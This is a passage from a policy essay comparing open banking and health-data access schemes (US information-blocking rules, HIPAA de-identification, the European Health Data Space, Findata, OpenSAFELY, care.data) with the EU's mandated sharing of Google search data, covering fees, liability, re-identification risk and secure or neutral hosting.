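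The sharpest dispute is over who pays for access. The CFPB's 2024 rule banned banks from charging for it, but in August 2026 the bureau was moving to lift the ban (PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026)). By November 2025, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had already agreed on fees with the companies responsible for most of the requests for its customers' data. The experts in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) expected either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on the fee terms.

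Banks argue that they pay for systems that mainly serve their competitors. A bank that earns nothing from its interface also has little reason to make it good. But fees let a bank set the price for a company that may be trying to take its customers, even though the customer has already agreed to share the data. At British rates of use, a fee of a tenth of a penny per call would cost an app about £1.80 per connection per year. A lender could easily absorb that, but a free budgeting app might not be able to.

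He, Huang and Zhou add a less obvious objection to leaving the price to the market. They argue that banks that may choose whether to sell their data are most willing to sell when sharing harms borrowers. This is probably because both lenders must gain from a sale, and their combined profits rise when they compete less.

Access is free under current UK law. In *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, HM Treasury asked whether banks should be able to charge for it. It also proposed commercial schemes for newer services, in which banks could charge fees at a centrally set price so that small companies would not have to bargain with each bank. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, could cap the price. The government promised to put the legislation before Parliament by the end of 2026 (Duncan, 2026, *Updates on Open Banking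 Future Entity and framework in Mansion House speech*).

Customers also need to know who will cover a loss. Under UK and EU payment law, the bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, even if it went through another company's app. The bank can then recover the money from the other company if that company was at fault. This gives customers one place to complain, but the bank has to pay first, which helps explain why banks are wary of unfamiliar apps.

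AI agents that act for customers complicate this arrangement, because it may be unclear whether the customer authorised a particular payment. HM Treasury asked whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for these agents. American banks are already moving to keep the agents out of customers' accounts, and lawyers expect litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

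### How far the comparison with search data holds

| | Open banking | Google's search data |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to the sharing | Each customer | A regulator or court |
| Whose record it is | The recipient has to know | Google has to hide it |
| Smallest useful amount | One person's account | Very many searches |
| The recipient's position | Already has the customer | Still has to attract users |
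| Main danger to individuals | Fraud, or worse terms for those who decline | Re-identification without having agreed |

The most important difference for competition is that payment data is useful in much smaller amounts than search data. A lender can judge its first applicant from a year of that person's payments, without having seen anybody else's account. Open banking can therefore help a company with ten customers, whereas search records are useful only in large quantities, and only to a company that already has its own search engine. So the rise in fintech investment is poor evidence that search data would attract start-ups in the same way.

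Open banking also brings an app users as well as data, because a bank shares a customer's records with an app that the customer has chosen. Customers can try the app without leaving their bank. A search engine, by contrast, can license every record Google offers and still have no users, and the Bing experiments suggest that most people will not switch unless something prompts them to try. Open banking took five years to reach 7 million users even with these advantages, so quick gains from search data are unlikely.

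The harm open banking does to people who decline to share their data does not arise under bulk sharing, because nobody can opt out. The lack of choice creates another problem for people who value their privacy. People often refuse when they can. Babina and colleagues cite a study of a German fintech in which the vast majority of applicants who shared a credit report would not also share their bank data.

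The danger of making one recipient too strong partly applies to sharing search data. A large chatbot company could pull further ahead of small search engines, much as a fintech with bank records and better software might pull ahead of the banks. The mechanism would differ because search engines do not set a price for each user according to risk. Google would also remain a far stronger rival than the retreating bank in the model.

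The lessons about standards and supervision apply more directly to search data, where the need for both is probably greater. When a bank's interface returns the wrong balance, the customer sees the mistake and complains, but if Google left out a tenth of the rare queries, a recipient would have no original to check against. The Commission found inconsistencies in Google's Irish test data only because it demanded access and ran its own checks.

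Contracts and liability work almost the opposite way for search data as they do in open banking. British law forbids banks to make a contract a condition of access, because a bank could use the negotiations to delay a competitor. European rules require recipients of search data to sign a contract, because the rules rely on contracts to prevent re-identification. A bank customer who loses money can see the payment on a statement and claim it back, but someone whose searches leaked from one of several recipients might never find out, and would struggle to prove which company was responsible. Audits therefore have to detect the problems that customers' complaints reveal in banking.

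Open banking is a much closer model for moving one person's chatbot history than for sharing Google's logs. A developer needs that history to adapt a model to the person. A user could log in to their old assistant, agree to share, and let a new one fetch the history through a standard interface. The new company would already have the user, and nobody would need to anonymise the history.

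## Health data mandates: controlled access and public trust

Unlike open banking, health data schemes often handle the records of millions of people at once, and medical records are at least as sensitive as search records. Governments have tried punishing organisations that withhold records, letting organisations release records with identifying details removed, and requiring researchers to analyse records on a computer system that the records never leave.

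### Penalties for withholding records

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, bans information blocking, which means doing something likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban covers doctors and hospitals, companies that make certified record-keeping software, and networks that pass records between them. It mostly helps those who need particular patients' records, such as a hospital treating someone from another town.

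A company that stores a hospital's records can gain by making them hard for its competitors to use. This conflict of interest, which Google shares, worried lawmakers. *Information blocking remains prevalent at the start of 21st Century Cures Act* (Everson, Patel and Adler-Milstein, 2021) reports a survey of the networks that exchange health records. Fifty-five percent said that software companies blocked information at least sometimes, and 42 percent said they routinely saw these companies set unreasonably high prices. The networks want the data, so they have a reason to complain, as Google's rivals do.

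The rules allow a holder to refuse a request to prevent harm, to protect privacy or security, or because the request is infeasible. A holder may also charge a fee that includes a reasonable profit. Each exception gives a company that does not want to share its data grounds for a dispute.

Enforcement has been slow. Software companies and networks risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the government only began enforcing these penalties in September 2023, almost seven years after the law passed. Hospitals and doctors have risked losing part of their Medicare payments since July 2024. In September 2025, after more than 1,000 complaints, the health department promised a crackdown, but it had not yet announced any penalties.

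In government surveys, the share of hospitals that could send, receive, find and integrate outside records rose from 46 percent in 2018 to 70 percent in 2023. The ban took effect only in 2021, and the government was also pushing hospitals towards standard interfaces, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the ban caused.

The Cures Act does not let companies sue each other for breaking its ban on information blocking, but one competitor used the ban in a state-law case. Real Time Medical Systems analyses nursing home records to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. PointClickCare, which stores many of those records, blocked Real Time's software with image puzzles that it could not solve. Real Time sued under Maryland's unfair competition law and cited the federal ban to show that the conduct was unfair. In March 2025 an appeals court upheld an order that stopped the blocking. Real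 Time could show immediate harm because it already had customers whose records it needed, which would be harder for a search engine that has never received Google's data.

### Releasing altered records

The US health privacy rule, issued under HIPAA, lets a hospital release records once it has de-identified them. Under the safe harbour method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, dates more precise than a year, and most places smaller than a state. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. The rule then no longer applies to the records, so the recipient needs no contract or audit and may resell them.

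The best-known attack on medical records came before these rules. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released state employees' hospital records without names, but with postcode, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and searched it for the governor, William Weld. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode. The privacy researcher Daniel Barth-Jones later objected that the list covered only a little over half of the city's residents, so a man who wasn't on it could also have matched. But newspapers had reported when Weld went to hospital, which made the match much more certain.

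Later studies measured how much the safe harbour helps.

| Study | Records | What the attacker knew | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and Lafky (2011), *Harder Than You Think* | 15,000 safe-harbour records | A commercial database of consumers | 2 records (0.013%) |
| Sweeney (2013), *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* | The state's hospital data | 81 news stories about people in hospital | 43% of the stories |
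| Yoo, Thaler and colleagues (2018), *Risks to Patient Privacy* | Maine's hospital data | News stories | 28.3% of the people named |
| The same | Maine's data after safe-harbour changes | News stories | 3.2% |
| The same | Vermont's hospital data | News stories | 34% |
| The same | Vermont's data after safe-harbour changes | News stories | 10.6% |

The percentages have different denominators because Kwok and Lafky tried to identify everybody in a dataset, while Sweeney and Yoo's team started with people who had been in the news, usually after an accident. Such people are easier to find, but a curious neighbour or colleague would know similar facts about somebody who had never been in the news. The Maine and Vermont figures suggest that altering the data removes most, but not all, of the risk from this kind of attacker.

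The safe harbour also works badly on long histories. In 2016 Australia's health department published up to 30 years of medical bills for 2.9 million people, with codes in place of names. In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) used public facts, such as dates of operations and births, to find records that matched seven prominent Australians, including members of parliament and a footballer. The codes tied each patient's records together, as in AOL's search logs. The European rules for Google's data separate each person's searches, but medical researchers usually need each patient's records linked. A study of whether a drug causes heart attacks, for example, has to follow the same patient from the prescription to the hospital.

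### Taking the analysis to the data

A secure processing environment lets researchers keep those histories. The records stay on a controlled system where approved people analyse them, and only results that don't identify anyone can be taken out. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, will make this the standard method across the EU for secondary use of health records, meaning use for purposes other than treating the patient.

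The duty to provide data covers hospitals, insurers, disease registries, drug and device companies, makers of wellness apps and others. Very small companies and individual researchers are exempt unless their country decides otherwise. Holders must provide data even if it contains trade secrets, but the national authority that grants access must protect those secrets and can refuse access if it is unable to do so.

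Any person or organisation, including a company, may apply for access, but only for a listed purpose. Public bodies can use the data for policy and official statistics. Others can use it for health research, which includes developing products and training, testing and evaluating algorithms and AI systems. A company could therefore train a model to detect tumours, but a general chatbot would be much harder to justify because the research has to benefit health or care. The regulation bans using the data for advertising or for decisions that harm people, such as raising somebody's insurance premium.

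People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can opt back in later. Countries may override an opt-out for some important public purposes. Fees must reflect costs, including the holder's cost of preparing the data. Countries can set lower fees for universities, public bodies and small companies.

The authority has three months to decide on an application, holders have three months to deliver the data, and the authority then has two months to make it available. If everyone takes the full time, a researcher waits eight months, or 14 if the authority also grants both possible extensions.

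These rules apply to most kinds of data from March 2029 and to some others, including genetic data, from March 2031. *EU sets digital ID rules for cross-border health data exchange* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the EU set rules on how patients and doctors prove their identity when somebody needs treatment abroad, which start to apply in 2027. For research, the Commission has sought comments on draft technical requirements for HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national authorities, as forschungsdaten.info's *EU-Kommission* reported. The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market* argues that the scheme could make Europe a global leader in health data, but this is a forecast because research access under the regulation has not begun.

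### Findata and OpenSAFELY

Finland's 2019 law on the secondary use of health and social data was an early test of controlled access. It created Findata, a single authority that approves requests for records from several organisations, combines the records and removes names. Before that, researchers had to apply to each organisation separately. Findata has three months to decide, with a possible extension of three more, and then 60 working days to deliver the data, so a project can wait about nine months even if Findata meets every deadline. In its early years, Findata received more applications than it could handle, and some took longer than the law allows.

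Findata has also charged €115 an hour to prepare the data, so a dataset that takes 40 hours costs €4,600, on top of fees for the permit and the secure environment. A drug company could easily pay this, but a doctoral student might have to give up the project. Since May 2022, researchers have also had to use an environment that has passed an official audit, and they have complained that this makes it difficult to work with universities abroad. Finland replaced many separate negotiations with a single application process, but that process still favours organisations with money and time.

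England's OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse family doctors' records without giving them the records. A team led by the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine set it up in spring 2020 to study COVID-19. The records stay in the data centres of the two software companies that already hold them. Researchers write their analysis code using invented records, and the system runs it on the real ones. Staff check the resulting tables for anything that could identify a patient before releasing them. Every piece of code and every run goes on a public log.

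Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY*, analysed the records of more than 17 million adults, 10,926 of whom had died, and published their first findings within weeks of starting. OpenSAFELY later covered more than 50 million people. Emergency rules had removed many of the usual legal steps, so an ordinary project outside an emergency would have taken longer. But the speed shows that working without direct access to the records need not slow researchers down, if the software is ready and the same kind of analysis can be run repeatedly.

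### How England lost patients' trust

OpenSAFELY succeeded in a country where an earlier programme had failed badly. In 2013 the National Health Service (NHS) announced care.data, which would copy family doctors' records to a central database and link them to hospital records. The NHS sent a leaflet to all 26 million households in January 2014, but only 29 percent of adults in a BBC poll remembered receiving one.

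A month later, newspapers reported that an NHS body had given 13 years of hospital data, covering 47 million patients, to a society of insurance actuaries. The NHS postponed care.data and cancelled it in July 2016. By then about 1.2 million people, roughly 2 percent of patients, had told the NHS not to pass on their data. For a time the NHS did not act on about 700,000 of these objections because it had no system for doing so.

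The government tried again in 2021 with a similar plan to collect family doctors' records, and gave people a few weeks to object. More than a million people opted out of NHS data sharing in one month, and the total passed three million, about 5 percent of patients. The government postponed the plan indefinitely and promised not to start until researchers could work on the data in a secure environment and patients who opted out later could have their data deleted.

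Opt-outs harm research more than their number suggests, because people who refuse may differ from those who stay. People who opt out can also be hard to win back, since each new programme reminds them of the last one. In 2021, three citizens' juries spent days hearing evidence on how the NHS had used data during the pandemic, and they supported OpenSAFELY more than the two other programmes they considered. Jurors had more information than most patients, and they were judging an emergency measure. Still, OpenSAFELY's public log and the absence of copies addressed the complaint that had ended care.data, that patients could not tell who had their records.

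Searchers cannot opt out under the European order, so they can only switch search engines or avoid certain searches. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found that people made fewer Google searches on sensitive subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. A leak of shared searches could have a similar effect, and the Commission would have no count of opt-outs to show that people were avoiding looking up symptoms.

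### Could rivals train ranking systems this way?

Health projects usually end once researchers have answered a question, whereas search companies rebuild their systems continuously. The table shows how rivals' intended uses of the data, as reported by PPC Land, would fit a system modelled on OpenSAFELY.

| Use of Google's data | What has to leave the environment | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a page layout | Totals, such as how often people click on a map | Good |
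| Training a ranking model | The trained model | Possible, with tests |
| Suggesting better queries | A model or a list of phrases | Possible, but rare phrases are risky |
| Finding missing pages to crawl | Web addresses, including obscure ones | Poor |

To train a ranking model, a rival would have to bring in the text of its own web pages as well as its code, because a model cannot learn which page suits a query without seeing the pages. The host would need a great deal of computing power, since Google's first European dataset had about 30 billion rows a quarter and records of individual searches would take up far more space.

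The trained model would then have to leave the controlled environment, and it can contain some of the data it was trained on. GRAIMATTER, a British research project, warned in 2022 that some kinds of model store some of their training records, and that ordinary checks on tables of results do not catch this. An examiner could test whether a ranking model reveals particular searches, much as recipients must already do under the European search decision. But a company that retrains every day could not wait for a person to approve each version, so the tests would have to be automatic.

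The list of web addresses is the hardest case. A health researcher can manage without results that describe very few patients, but a small search engine most needs the pages that few people visit. Releasing only the addresses that many people had clicked would leave out the page about a rare illness, while releasing all of them would give out the data that the controlled environment was meant to hold.

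Engineers also learn by looking at failures. An engineer who can read the grand prix session sees at once why the first results were wrong, whereas one who received only totals would have to guess. Findata's approach would allow this, since approved researchers can see the records inside the secure environment, but OpenSAFELY's would not. Training a ranking system inside a secure environment therefore seems feasible, with some loss of quality and convenience, but building an index there does not.

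The health regulation lets researchers work on records that still carry a code for each patient if anonymous data would not serve the purpose, and the secure environment provides much of the protection. By contrast, Article 6(11) requires Google to anonymise data before sharing it, so a secure environment could add to anonymisation but not replace it. Rivals could not get access to people's full search histories just by agreeing to view them in a secure environment.

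### A neutral host

An environment hosted by Google would have been the most secure design, but with the host that rivals trusted least. The Commission rejected it after its own experts had trouble with Google's test system, where Desfontaines complains of delays and arbitrary technical limits. Rivals might have got better service than the experts did, but Google would have had a reason to run the environment badly, and rivals' staff would have found it hard to prove that a slow connection was deliberate.

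A company that hosts its rivals' work also learns what they are doing. In March 2026 Google suggested replacing the single dataset with several smaller ones for particular uses. The Commission objected that rivals would have to reveal sensitive plans to Google to get a suitable dataset. Rivals that trained their models on Google's machines would reveal much more, including their code, unless the system hid this information from Google.

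These objections are to Google as the host, and a neutral host would resolve most of them. An independent body like Open Banking Limited could hold the search data. Google would send it each day's records, and approved rivals would work on the data there, so there would be one copy to steal instead of a dozen. That copy would be a more tempting target, though, and if the host failed, every rival would have to stop work at once.

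One response to the Commission's consultation, digidata's *Beyond Privacy Friction*, proposes a more flexible version. Rivals could download data on common queries. Anonymised data that still carries a somewhat higher risk would stay in a clean room (a shared environment that releases only approved results) or in escrow under a regulator's supervision. Data that cannot meet the anonymity standard would never go to rivals, though the host might use it to train a model, test that model for leaks and then give rivals the model.

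This is the most promising use of the health model for search, because it could recover some information from the rare queries that the present rules delete. It also has the least evidence. Nobody has measured how much a ranking model trained this way would help a small search engine. Rivals would also have to trust a model that somebody else had designed. The proposal treats all personal details in a query as a privacy risk to the searcher, so its anonymity standard would delete more queries than the Commission's does.

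A neutral host would not solve every problem with Google's role, since Google would still produce the data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* that DuckDuckGo asked in October 2026 who checks Google's figures for its own costs and for how much its filters remove. The Commission may audit the costs itself, but Google, unlike the recipients, does not have to pass independent audits. A host that received the data before filtering could check the filters, but it would then hold millions of people's identifiable searches, which is a much greater responsibility.

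Rivals could try a limited form of neutral hosting without a new law. The European decision lets a recipient use subcontractors if they work inside its separate environment. Several small search engines could hire the same specialist company to run their environments and share the cost of its security staff. Each would still need its own licence and audit, and the specialist would have to keep their copies of the data apart, so this would save money without reducing the number of copies.

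The European Data Protection Board warned the Commission in May that the draft search rules might not be easy to transfer to other cases or sufficient to achieve anonymisation there (Talus, 2026). It also asked the Commission to monitor how the rules work. A hospital that copied the rule about 50 users per word would protect its patients poorly, because a list of common diagnoses in an uncommon order can still identify one person.
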